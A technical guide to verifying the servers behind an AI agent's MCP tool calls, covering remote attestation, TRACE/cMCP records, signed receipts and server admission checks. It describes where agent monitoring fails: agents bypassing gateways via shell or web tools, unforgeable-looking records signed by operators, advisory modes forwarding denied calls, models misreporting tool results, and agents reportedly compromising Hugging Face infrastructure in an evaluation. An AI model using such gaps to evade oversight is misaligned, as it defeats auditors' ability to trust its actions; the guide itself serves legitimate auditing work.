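# How to verify the servers behind an AI agent's attested tool calls

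## What a tool call is, who runs the server, and what attestation can show

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside a program that can act on other software. The model acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. A separate program, the tool server, executes each call and returns a result. People outside the organisation that runs the agent, such as auditors, customers or evaluators of AI systems, may later need to establish what the server did, and may have no reason to take that organisation's word for it. Signed records and hardware-backed proofs can provide part of the answer, and how much they provide depends mostly on who runs the server.

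For example, after a refund goes through, a retailer's support agent might send a request to a ticket server to set ticket T-17 to "resolved". The model generates the request as text on machines that belong to the model's developer. The retailer's application recognises the text as a tool call and passes it to a gateway, a program that checks calls against the retailer's rules, forwards them and records them. The gateway sends the request over the internet to the company that sells the ticket service. There, a load balancer picks one of several identical copies of the ticket server. That copy writes to a database, and the reply "Ticket T-17 updated" returns along the same path. The retailer is the operator, and the ticket company is the provider. The provider relies on two more firms, the cloud company that rents it machines and the manufacturer of the processors in those machines.

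Because the reply is only text, a server that wrote nothing to the database could return the same words, and the gateway would still accurately record the call and the reply.

### How MCP carries the call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic and a wider open-source community develop. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

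Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application, here the retailer's support program. It creates a separate client to exchange messages with each server it uses. "Server" means a program, wherever it runs. A local server runs on the host's machine. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) rules, the client launches it as a subprocess and communicates with it through its standard input and output. A remote server uses the other standard transport in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), receiving each message as an HTTP request to a single web address.

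A client sends a `tools/list` request to find out what tools a server offers. The server returns each tool's name, description and argument schema, which the model uses to choose among the tools. The server supplies these descriptions itself. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations about a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but whether the server can be trusted is what a verifier is trying to establish. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) draft specification classes tools as arbitrary code execution and states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

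The call itself is short. The client sends it as an HTTP request whose headers repeat the method and the tool's name, so that a gateway can route it without reading the body. For T-17 the body would look roughly like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "update_ticket",
   "arguments": {"ticket": "T-17", "status": "resolved"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
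     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The result contains a marker that the work is complete, the text of the reply and an error flag. It may also include the server's name and version, but the server fills those in itself, and two unrelated servers can use the same name. Neither message contains proof of which code ran.

### What changed on 28 July 2026

Under the previous version of MCP, a client first opened a session with a remote server. It sent an `initialize` request, the server answered with a session identifier, and every later request carried that identifier. A May 2026 release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) shows the old and new forms of the same call. In the old form, the identifier tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued it. The July release removed the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries everything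 a server needs to process it, so any copy behind an ordinary load balancer can answer.

This makes servers easier to run and somewhat harder to verify. If the agent reads T-17 and then updates it, different machines may handle the two calls, and a check on the first machine does not cover the second. The verifier needs evidence about every copy that might answer, or evidence that comes with each call. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, argues for evidence with each call, on the ground that no single component observes a whole interaction any more. His article makes the case for cMCP, an open-source gateway. That last point about components is slightly overstated, because a gateway that carries all of an operator's traffic still observes every call, though there is no longer reason to think that one copy of the server answered them all.

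A single action can also appear as more than one request. Suppose the ticket server needs confirmation before it closes T-17. It returns an interim result requesting input, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached and a new request number. Another copy of the server may handle the retry. A dropped connection can also lead to a second request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses the response stream must issue the request again under a new number, although the first attempt may already have changed the ticket. A verifier therefore can't assume that the number of calls in a record equals the number of actions.

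The new design helps in one respect, because the link between two calls now appears in the arguments, where a record can capture it. A server that needs to keep state between calls, such as an open database transaction, returns an explicit handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. Sessions still exist, though, because clients that support both versions fall back to the `initialize` exchange when they connect to an older server. A verifier should therefore check which protocol version each recorded request used.

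### Who controls the machine

Anyone with administrative control of an ordinary machine can replace the program on it, edit the program's memory, or copy its signing keys and use them to sign forged replies. Tool servers are therefore best classified by who has that control, because that determines who could have falsified the execution.

The retailer might run the ticket server itself, as a subprocess of the support application or on rented machines, so that the party whose conduct is in question also controls the evidence. If the ticket company runs the server, it can alter the execution but the retailer cannot. The model's developer may also run tools next to the model, such as web search or code execution, which gives it control of both the request and its execution. When a developer tests its own agent on its own servers, it is operator, developer and host at once, and an outsider has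 no independent party to ask.

The company that runs a server may not have written its code. The retailer could download the ticket company's server and run it unmodified or with two lines changed.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (January 2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, sorts deployments differently. In its all-local pattern, client and server share a machine. In the single-tenant pattern, the client connects to a remote server that serves one customer. In the multi-tenant pattern, many customers share a server. The paper still assumes sessions, but the patterns do not depend on them.

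| Who controls the machine | How T-17 might reach it | Who could falsify the execution | Matching coalition pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The retailer runs the ticket server on its own or rented machines | The retailer, and any cloud company it rents from | All-local or single-tenant |
| Outside provider | The ticket company runs the server for its customers | The ticket company, and its cloud company | Single-tenant or multi-tenant |
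| Model's developer | The developer runs a ticket tool beside the model | The developer, and its cloud company | Usually multi-tenant |

The two schemes do not line up because they serve different purposes. "Single-tenant" describes who shares the server, not who has the administrator's password, which either the retailer or the ticket company could hold. The coalition is mainly concerned with keeping attackers out and customers apart. One of its examples is a May 2025 flaw at Asana, a maker of work-management software, which let data cross between customer organisations and affected up to 1,000 enterprises. A verifier of T-17 is worried instead that the host itself gave a false answer. The coalition's advice touches on this worry by recommending that shared servers offer remote attestation where possible.

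### From a hash to a measurement

Remote attestation is a way to learn what code a distant machine has loaded without trusting the machine's owner. It relies on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash of the ticket server's program can therefore identify that program. To sign a message, the holder of a private key uses it to compute a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly those bytes.

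Signatures alone give little protection against the party that controls the machine. If the ticket company keeps the signing key on its server, it can sign a false "Ticket T-17 updated" message as easily as a true one.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect part of a machine from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and stops the operating system and the administrator from reading or changing it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two TEEs that the coalition names, each protect a whole virtual machine. The processor also signs statements about what runs inside the TEE, using a key that the owner is not supposed to be able to extract.

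The central item in such a statement is the measurement, a hash of the code and configuration that the protected machine loaded. Where several components load one after another, designs commonly fold them into one running value:

*M*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*M*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *H*(component))

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component the start-up process measures and on the order in which they load, so swapping a library changes the value only if the process measures libraries.

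A measurement is just a string of digits, so the verifier needs a reference value, the measurement to expect, from a source it trusts. Ideally, the provider publishes its source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same bytes. The verifier can then compute the reference value itself. Otherwise, someone has to vouch that the measurement matches the software, and if that is the ticket company, much of the benefit is lost.

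The ticket company could also save an attestation from a month when it ran the honest program and present it today. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only an attestation that contains it. The processor must therefore have signed the attestation after the verifier sent the nonce.

### One remote attestation, step by step

*RFC 9334*, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, names the parties in attestation. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy and produces attestation results, and a relying party uses the results to decide whether to trust the attester. According to a 2026 draft among IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, the verifier also needs trusted reference values and endorsements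 from endorsers. An endorsement is typically a statement, signed by the chip maker, that a given key belongs to a genuine processor.

Suppose that the ticket company runs its server in a TEE and an auditor wants to rely on it.

1. The chip maker, as endorser, signs a certificate for the processor's attestation key. This happens long before anyone opens ticket T-17.
2. The ticket company publishes its source code. An independent laboratory builds the program and publishes the measurement, say `9f3c…`, as the reference value.
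3. The verifier draws a nonce and sends it to the ticket server.
4. The protected machine, as attester, hands the processor the nonce and a hash of the server's public key. The processor returns evidence: a signed statement that contains both, along with the measurement.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It checks that the firmware has no known flaws and that debugging access is off, and it looks for its own nonce. Then it compares the measurement with `9f3c…`.
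6. The verifier sends its result to the auditor, the relying party, who decides whether to accept what the server signed about T-17.

The auditor needs the public key in step 4 to check replies, because the processor does not sign them. If the matching private key exists only inside the protected machine, a reply signed with that key came from the program that the processor measured.

If the ticket company had altered the program to report success without writing anything, the measurement would differ from `9f3c…` and step 5 would fail. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a client can then refuse to deal with the server and withhold credentials from it. One organisation may fill several roles, and an auditor with the right software can act as its own verifier. If the retailer does the verification and forwards only the result, the auditor must again trust the retailer.

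Chip makers use their own binary formats for evidence. The Entity Attestation Token, which the IETF published as RFC 9711 in 2025, is a common format that can carry raw evidence or a verifier's results. It is a signed set of fields, in JSON or a compact binary encoding called CBOR, with standard places for the nonce, the hardware model, the debugging status and the measurements. A shared format saves verifiers from writing a new parser for every chip, but it doesn't make the claims true.

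A transparency log is a public, append-only list, usually built as a tree of hashes. Its operator regularly signs a short digest of the whole list. Anyone who kept an earlier digest can check that the current list still contains every earlier entry unchanged. A provider that publishes its reference values in the log therefore cannot replace one later without leaving a trace.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

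If every step succeeds, the auditor knows that a genuine processor measured a particular program as it loaded. This assumes that the chip maker's keys are safe, that the firmware beneath the protected area is sound, and that nobody has physically tampered with the machine. The last assumption matters because researchers have extracted attestation keys from fully patched systems. Siddique, who argues for this kind of evidence, sets out these conditions himself and writes that the evidence narrows the set of parties one must trust but does not eliminate it.

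A valid attestation does not show that the program works correctly. For example, the published ticket server might report success as soon as it has queued an update, even though the queue sometimes loses entries. If it loses the update to T-17, the ticket stays open while the reply reads "updated". The attestation is still valid, because the code that loaded is exactly the code that the laboratory built. The coalition's paper notes that TEEs cannot mitigate vulnerabilities in the running code. An attacker who exploits a flaw after start-up may also leave the launch measurement unchanged. Someone has to read and test the code to find out what it does, and the attestation then ties their findings to the machine that answered.

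An attestation also covers only the protected machine that produced it. The database row for T-17 may be on another machine that has no attestation. Similarly, an attestation of the gateway does not cover the ticket server. According to Siddique, the signed records that cMCP produces (in a format named TRACE) cover which tools the agent called and how the gateway's policy decided each call, but attestation of the tool server is left for a later phase.

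## Read the tool-call record and find where its proof ends

Suppose the retailer's gateway is cMCP, and the retailer sends an auditor the record of the session in which its agent closed ticket T-17. The record follows TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification for hardware-attested records of what AI agents do. The auditor has to separate the statements that the hardware supports from those that depend on trusting someone, and notice what is missing.

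OPAQUE, a confidential-computing vendor, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would give it vendor-neutral governance. The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads of a Python package are a poor guide to how many organisations rely on it. The announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the coalition's name no longer appeared in either organisation's statement, so an auditor should not assume that the coalition supports the format. Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer, so his admissions about cMCP's limits are more persuasive than his praise.

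### The fields, in the order to check them

The project's README, AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, lists the main fields of a record as of October 2026. For the T-17 session they would look roughly like this, with invented values and simplified names inside the entry:

```
{"trace": {
   "eat_profile": "tag:agentrust-io.com,2026:trace-v0.2",
   "runtime": {"platform": "amd-sev-snp", "measurement": "c9e4…"},
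   "policy": {"bundle_hash": "b2c3…"},
   "cnf": {"jwk": "(the gateway's public key)"},
   "tool_transcript": {
     "hash": "d4e5…", "call_count": 1,
     "entries": [{"tool": "update_ticket",
                  "data_class": "confidential",
                  "decision": "allow"}]}},
 "gateway": {"audit_chain": {"root": "…", "tip": "…", "length": 1}},
 "signature": "…"}
```

The auditor should tie the signing key to the hardware before using the key to check everything else. The signature is the wrong place to start because anyone can generate a key pair, put the public key in a false record and give that record a valid signature.

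1. Read `eat_profile` and `platform`, which identify the version of the format and the type of hardware. If the gateway ran in software mode, no hardware evidence exists and the auditor depends on the retailer from here on.
2. Check the hardware report behind `runtime` against the chip maker's certificates, and compare the measurement with a reference value.
3. Confirm that the same hardware report covers the public key in `cnf`. This ties the key to the gateway that the processor measured.
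4. Use that key to check `signature`, which covers the whole record.
5. Check how old the record and the hardware report are.
6. Compare `bundle_hash` with the hash of the policy that the retailer was supposed to enforce.
7. Ask for the audit log, recompute its hashes, and compare the outcome with `audit_chain` and `tool_transcript`.

The `cmcp verify` command automates much of this. It requires only the record's file name, and the auditor supplies the expected policy hash, maximum age, trusted key and audit log as options. Without them, the command has nothing outside the record to check those values against.

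The platform field deserves a close look because the platforms cMCP supports offer different levels of assurance. cMCP can run on a TPM, a security chip that stores and signs measurements but does not encrypt a running program's memory. AgenTrust rates this option as medium assurance and full TEEs as high. cMCP's automatic detection checks for Azure's confidential machines first, then a TPM, then plain SEV-SNP or TDX, so a machine with both a TPM and SEV-SNP can produce the weaker TPM evidence. Siddique reported in July that the project had tested its SEV-SNP and TDX verifiers on evidence from real hardware, but had not yet tested the TPM path this way.

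Step 2 also involves two kinds of measurement. Before it serves any calls, the gateway hashes its installed code, policy and configuration. On SEV-SNP and TDX, it puts the digest into `report_data`, a field of the hardware report that software inside the TEE fills in. The processor itself computes the launch measurement. A digest with the expected value is therefore good evidence only if the launch measurement matches an image that the auditor knows computes the digest correctly. Earlier records may prove less, because the June 2026 README for *cMCP* mentions only the policy's hash going into the report.

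By default, the gateway treats a hardware attestation as valid for 86,400 seconds (24 hours). A call at 5 p.m. can therefore rely on a hardware report from 6 p.m. the day before, unless the gateway reloaded its policy in between, which triggers a new report. The record's own date matters too. The sample record in AgenTrust's *TRACE*, the specification's package page from June 2026, has an issue time that decodes to 23 June 2025, but the registry address in the same record is dated 23 June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in the example, but a maximum-age check would catch this kind of error.

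Even when the policy hash matches, the auditor needs to know the gateway's mode, which determines how it applies the policy. In the default "enforcing" mode, the gateway does not forward a call that the policy denies. In "advisory" mode, it logs the denial and forwards the call anyway, so an entry marked "deny" may describe a call that the ticket server received and carried out. In "silent" mode, it evaluates the policy but neither blocks nor logs anything. The June sample has a field for the mode, and later versions of the gateway measure the configuration file that sets it.

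Some fields are only as reliable as the source of their contents. The June sample includes a hash of the weights of a model that Anthropic hosts. A gateway that calls a hosted model never holds the weights, so it could only have copied the hash from elsewhere. The signature shows that the gateway included the hash but doesn't show that the hash is correct.

The audit chain works like the running measurement in remote attestation. For each log entry *e*<sub>i</sub>, the gateway computes

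*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>i</sub>)

and the last value becomes the `tip`. If the retailer later edits, removes or reorders an entry, the recomputed tip no longer matches the signed one. The auditor does need the entries to carry out this test. A signed tip on its own only prevents the retailer from substituting a different log later.

### What the record contains about the server's reply

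According to AgenTrust, each transcript entry contains the tool's name, a data class and the gateway's decision. The example entry shows that the gateway allowed a call to `update_ticket` involving confidential data. It does not include the ticket number or the reply "Ticket T-17 updated". The audit log may hold more about the call, which is another reason to ask for it. However, the README describes the gateway as appending "the call and its decision" and does not mention the result. The June sample contained only a hash and a count of calls.

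The README's table only summarizes the fields. The project's schema defines what a record can contain, so an auditor who needs the reply should check there for a hash of the tool's output. There is little reason to expect one, because in July Siddique listed coverage of the server's own response as future work. Unless the schema or the audit log provides such a hash, the auditor should treat the reply as unproven text from the retailer.

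The hardware evidence also ends at the gateway's outgoing connection. In October the README still described the upstream tool server as a separate component outside the TEE. cMCP is a developer preview, so this could change quickly. The project's STATUS.md separates what it ships from what it plans, and an auditor with a newer record should read that file before assuming the boundary hasn't moved.

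Adding a hash of the reply to the record would take little extra work, because the gateway already handles the reply. The auditor could then check that the text the retailer presents is the text the gateway received. But the hash would still match if the ticket server had sent false information.

### Who holds the signing key

Two software designs already record a hash of the reply, though the keys behind them give an outsider much less.

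*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a runtime that executes tool calls for a model and writes a signed receipt for each one. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, a result count, and a few facts from the output, such as senders' names. The model cannot forge a receipt because it never sees the signing key. NabaOS is meant to catch models that invent or misreport results. In a test on 1,800 simulated responses, 1,200 of which contained planted errors, it detected 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses.

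An auditor is in a different position. NabaOS signs with an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key:

*t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*)

To check *t*, the auditor has to compute the same function with the same *k*, so it can't check anything unless the retailer shares *k*. Even then, the auditor can confirm only that someone with the key produced *t*, and the retailer could have written the receipt on the day of the audit. Once the auditor has *k*, it could have written the receipt too, so the receipt would not convince a third party. A public-key signature lets the auditor check receipts without being able to forge them, because the key that checks signatures cannot produce them. However, a retailer that holds the private key can still sign whatever it likes.

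NabaOS also has a smaller gap. Basu writes that changing the result count invalidates the signature, but the published formula covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change "3 results" to "5 results" without the key. An auditor who has the raw output can still find the discrepancy through the output hash. It is worth checking that a receipt's signature covers a field before relying on that field.

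*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing key out of the agent's process into a separate proxy. The proxy launches the tool server, strips signing secrets from the settings it passes on, and signs a receipt for each call with an Ed25519 key, a common type of public-key signature. Maxwell tested it on 40 calls, ten each of normal completions, tool errors, rejected parameters and servers that crashed halfway. The proxy classified all 40 as intended and leaked no keys. In a separate test, verification rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered. These were local servers running scripted cases, so the results show that the software follows its design but provide little evidence of how it would perform in the field.

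The receipts include a flag for whether the tool executed, but the proxy only infers this from the traffic. If the ticket server crashes mid-call, for instance, the proxy records the call as executed but unsuccessful, although it cannot know whether the server had already changed the ticket. Maxwell also acknowledges that a server that returns a false success message produces "a validly signed false receipt". For now, the proxy handles only local servers directly, so a remote server like the ticket company's needs a local bridge or a recorder inside the agent's process.

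Maxwell assumes an honest operating system and an honest host application, and the retailer controls both. The design protects the retailer against its own agent, but an auditor who doubts the retailer gains almost nothing from the separate process. As AgenTrust points out, anyone who holds a software signing key can rebuild a valid audit chain after the fact. Many other designs share this weakness. *Notarized Agents* (2026) examines several receipt protocols in which an agent platform, gateway or proxy on the operator's side holds the key, and proposes that the receiving service sign instead. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, adds an optional second signature by the caller. If the ticket company signs, the retailer can no longer invent a reply on its own, although the ticket company can still sign a false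 one.

Hardware can keep the key from the operator. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses such hardware to show users that an agent's developer ran the safety filter it advertised. The developer puts a public wrapper program containing the filter into a TEE on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's isolation software, the Nitro hypervisor, measures the wrapper, so a verifier has to trust Amazon to measure it correctly. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent as a secret input. For each answer, the TEE platform signs the measurement together with Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the user's input and *r* is the agent's response. Verification failed, as it should, in all 10 trials with a modified filter, all 100 with an altered attestation and all 100 with an altered response. Running inside the TEE made the filters and the agent 25%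 to 38% slower, and producing an attestation took another tenth of a second.

Here *r* is the agent's final response to the user, not a tool server's response to the agent. The wrapper's public code determines which outside services it contacts and how, and Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust those services. They also warn that the private agent, which the measurement does not cover, may be able to bypass the filter if it can run commands inside the TEE. They suggest allowing the developer to load only prompts that cannot execute.

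| Design | Who could forge a record | What the record contains about the tool server's reply |
|---|---|---|
| NabaOS (Basu) | Anyone with the shared secret | A hash of the output |
| Epistemic Guard (Maxwell) | Anyone who controls the host machine | A hash of the output and a success flag |
| cMCP in a TEE (AgenTrust) | Someone who defeats the TEE or a flaw in the gateway | No hash of the reply among the documented fields |
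| Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | Amazon, or someone who defeats its TEE or exploits a flaw in the wrapper | Only a hash of the agent's final response |

### From "the gateway forwarded it" to "the server did it"

Even a record that nobody could have forged describes events at the gateway, while "the ticket server set T-17 to resolved" is a claim about another machine. To get from one to the other, the auditor needs five links:

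1. The agent issued the call.
2. The gateway forwarded the call unaltered.
3. The call reached the ticket company's server.
4. That server ran code that the auditor knows to carry out such calls correctly.
5. The result returned unaltered.

A cMCP record that passes every check is good evidence for link 2 if the gateway's decision was "allow". The policy can also make the gateway redact part of a call, and the server then receives something different from what the agent wrote. Link 1 needs slightly more than the record, because cMCP accepts requests from anyone who presents the right access token. If an employee has the token, a call by the employee may look just like a call by the agent. The record does not establish link 3 or link 4, and it helps with link 5 only if it includes a hash of the reply.

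Some arithmetic shows how much the weak links matter. Suppose that the auditor is 99% confident in each of links 1, 2, 3 and 5, but only 70% confident in link 4, because the ticket company has a decent reputation and offers no evidence about its code. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. All five links have to hold, so the claim as a whole cannot be more likely than its least likely link. It also cannot be less likely than what remains after subtracting every link's chance of failure:

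1 − Σ(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) ≤ *P*(all links hold) ≤ min *p*<sub>i</sub>

The chances of failure add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.34, so the probability that every link holds is between 0.66 and 0.70. If the links fail independently, it is 0.99<sup>4</sup> × 0.70, or about 0.67. Independence is doubtful when one party controls several links, as the retailer would if it ran both the ticket server and the gateway. But the bounds hold however the failures are related.

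If the retailer buys better hardware and has the gateway's code formally verified, making links 1 and 2 certain, the range becomes 0.68 to 0.70. Making links 3 and 5 certain as well brings the total to exactly 0.70, and further spending on the gateway cannot raise it. If the auditor instead obtains evidence that raises confidence in the server's code to 0.95, and nothing else changes, the range becomes 0.91 to 0.95. Even with somewhat different numbers, improving the stronger links does little when one link is far weaker than the rest.

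A claim that depends on fewer links can exceed the ceiling. "The gateway forwarded a call to `update_ticket`" depends only on link 2, at 0.99. Attributing the call to the agent adds link 1, for at least 0.98 together. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the agent tried to use a forbidden tool, or whether the retailer's policy stopped it, because neither answer depends on the ticket server's honesty. A customer whose ticket is still open needs to know what the ticket server did. A TRACE record can support a claim about what an agent asked for and what the gateway let through, but not about what another company's server did next. OPAQUE's chief executive said that wide use of TRACE would make it possible both to limit what agents may do and to prove what they did, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The claim about proof is too strong for agents that act through other companies'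 servers.

### Calls that never reached the gateway

The auditor may also want to show that something did not happen, such as the agent issuing a second refund. This is harder, because a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. Khare notes of the tracing tool AgentTrace that a valid hash chain shows that nobody changed the captured events, but it cannot show that the tool captured every important event.

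An agent can bypass a gateway in several ordinary ways. If it can run shell commands or has a built-in tool for web requests, it can contact the ticket service directly. Maxwell therefore claims complete coverage only for agents that have no such route. Basu describes the NabaOS ledger as complete because the runtime writes one receipt for every call, but this applies only to calls that the runtime executes. When autonomous agents run their own tools, NabaOS has no receipts for the intermediate steps and has to check the agent's output afterwards, for example by fetching the web pages it cites. Tools that the model's developer runs beside the model are especially difficult to cover, since those calls may never touch the retailer's network.

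Calls that did pass through the gateway can go missing too. By default cMCP produces one record per session, so a retailer could hand over the record of a clean session and withhold another. The signed length of the audit chain shows whether entries are missing from a session's record, but not whether a whole session has been withheld. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising and auditing agents' actions on a local machine, states a similar limit for its receipts. Each receipt comes with the day's log up to the selected entry and doesn't cover later entries or undisclosed logs.

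The most direct way to show that no other route existed is to run the agent on a machine whose only outgoing connection leads to the gateway, and to include the network rules in what the hardware measures. cMCP's documentation includes an experimental Linux sandbox of this general kind, with tests that try to bypass it. A failed bypass is evidence only against the route that was tried, not against routes nobody thought to test. Configuration files alone are even weaker evidence. After OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OPAQUE argued that documented policies and sandbox configurations do not prove which controls remained in force. That is correct, and it applies equally to the records that OPAQUE promotes, because a gateway's record would contain nothing about an attack that went around the gateway.

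Restricting credentials gives some protection even if the sandbox leaks. If the ticket service accepts changes only when they are made with a credential that exists inside the gateway's TEE, an agent that finds another way onto the internet still cannot change a ticket through the ordinary interface. The auditor would have to ask the ticket company which credentials are active for the retailer's account, since an administrator may have created a second one.

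The ticket company's own log is probably the best check where it is available. The auditor asks for every change made under the retailer's account during the period and matches each one to a call in the gateway's record. A change without a matching call reveals another route, even one the auditor hadn't thought of. The auditor should match individual actions rather than compare totals, since retries can make the totals differ innocently. This check works only for services that the auditor knows to ask, and only as far as the auditor trusts the ticket company's log. But the retailer would need the ticket company's help to hide a call.

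Finding withheld sessions requires preparation. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a system for checking evidence in agent evaluations, issues a ticket for each assigned run and a checkpoint before the runs begin. A ticket without a matching record then points to a missing run. The system could detect missing runs this way only in a new experiment with 15 agent profiles under two conditions. It could check the 1,392 older records it imported as a batch, but it could not issue tickets for them retroactively. Public registries of records can reveal that a published record was removed, but not that a record was never submitted.

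## Check which server was reached and whether it was approved

The retailer's record shows that the gateway forwarded a call to `update_ticket`, and the auditor now wants to know where the call went. The answer "to the approved ticket server" combines four claims, and evidence for one of them does little to support the others.

| What the auditor wants to know | Who checks it during the call | What the auditor can obtain later |
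|---|---|---|
| Which domain answered | The gateway, using the server's TLS certificate | The certificate and perhaps a recorded handshake |
| Whether the client had permission to call | The ticket server, using an OAuth token | The log of the service that issues tokens |
| Whether the retailer had approved this server and this tool | The gateway, using a signed document and a list of tools | Copies of both, and the gateway's log |
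| Whether the tool's definition was the one that someone reviewed | The gateway, using a hash or a signature | The signed definition and the hash from the review |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project divides the work similarly. Under its charter, the project's Security Interest Group covers the approval of servers and later changes to their tools, while other groups handle TLS and OAuth.

### The domain and the permission to call it

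TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol behind `https` addresses. When the gateway connects to `mcp.tickets.example`, the server presents a certificate that ties the domain to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The holder of that key may be a load balancer or another company that handles the ticket company's traffic, so the certificate doesn't identify a particular machine or program. It also doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that `evil.example` can have a valid certificate too.

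When the gateway connects, it has good evidence of which domain it reached, but the auditor can rely on little of that evidence later. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the keys that protect its messages, so the retailer could fabricate both sides of an exchange and encrypt them convincingly. A recorded handshake shows at most that the holder of the domain's key answered a connection, not what the two sides then sent each other.

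OAuth protects the MCP server from unauthorised clients. An authorisation server issues an access token to the client, which attaches it to each call. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, the token names the MCP server it is for, and any other server must reject it. This keeps strangers away from the retailer's tickets but gives the retailer no reason to trust the ticket company. Afterwards, the auditor can ask whoever runs the authorisation server which tokens it issued and when. A signed token doesn't prove that anyone used it, only that it was issued. The auditor should not collect live tokens, because anyone who holds one can usually use it.

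### How Attested Tool-Server Admission works

Neither TLS nor OAuth records whether the retailer decided to use the ticket server. Attested Tool-Server Admission adds a check for that decision to the gateway, without changing any MCP message. Metere's company, Enclawed, built it for its own agent software and ships it with that software.

The ticket company publishes a small signed document at a well-known address, which is a fixed path on its domain where clients know to look. For the ticket server, with invented values, it might be:

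```
{"v": 1,
 "id": "mcp.tickets",
 "publisher": "ticket-company",
 "version": "2.3.1",
 "clearance": "confidential",
 "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
 "netAllowedHosts": ["mcp.tickets.example"],
 "signerKeyId": "ticket-company-2026",
 "signature": "…"}
```

The `clearance` field gives the most sensitive class of data the server may receive, on an ordered scale. The signature covers every field except itself. Before signing, the signer writes out those fields in a fixed order so that the gateway can rebuild the same bytes.

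The gateway needs to know whose signatures count. Its operator installs a trust root in advance, a list of public keys that also gives the clearance levels each key's holder may vouch for. The software locks this list at start-up, so that an agent acting on malicious instructions cannot add a key. The gateway then fetches the document and refuses the server at the first check that fails:

1. The document parses, and its capabilities include `mcp-server`. This prevents someone from reusing a signed file made for another purpose.
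2. It has a signature and names a signer.
3. The signer's key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows that signer to vouch for the claimed clearance.
6. The signature is valid.
7. The clearance is high enough for the data: rank(server) ≥ rank(required).
8. If the document lists hosts, the server's host is one of them.

On the default scale, "internal" has rank 1 and "confidential" has rank 2, so a server with only internal clearance would fail check 7 if T-17 contained confidential data. Check 5 stops the ticket company from using its own valid signature to raise its clearance. Metere describes the order of the checks as relevant to security, but a server has to pass all eight, so reordering them wouldn't change which servers are admitted. It would change only the reason in the log and the amount of wasted work.

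Without check 8, origin binding, an attacker could copy the ticket company's document, serve it from another domain and pass the first seven checks. The list of hosts is inside the signed data, so the attacker can't edit it. But the list is optional, and a document without one is valid from any address. An auditor should treat a missing list as a defect.

Approval covers only the tools listed in each server's registry entry. The gateway refuses a call to any other tool before it sends anything, even if the server advertises that tool. It also repeats the clearance check at each call. If the retailer's list contains only `update_ticket`, a manipulated agent that asks for `delete_ticket` gets an error. Gateways differ in how they treat an empty list, so an auditor who finds one needs to know which convention applied. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, permits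 every tool when the list is empty.

### What the approval leaves for an auditor

The gateway writes its decisions to a hash-chained log. Going by Metere's table of events, an entry for an accepted server contains the clearance and the name of the signer's key, but only entries for refused tools include the tool's name. So the auditor also needs that day's registry entry and a saved copy of the server's document to show that the retailer had approved `update_ticket` on the day in question.

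The "enclaved" edition of the software refuses a server that fails a check. The "open" edition writes a warning but lets the host proceed, so a call may still have gone ahead after an `mcp.connect.warn` entry.

In Metere's threat model, the host and its trust root are trusted. That is reasonable for protecting the retailer from a manipulated agent, but the retailer can restart the gateway with different keys or rewrite a log that nobody else has a copy of. The approval would be better evidence if the check ran inside a hardware-attested gateway and the measurement covered the trust root and the tool lists.

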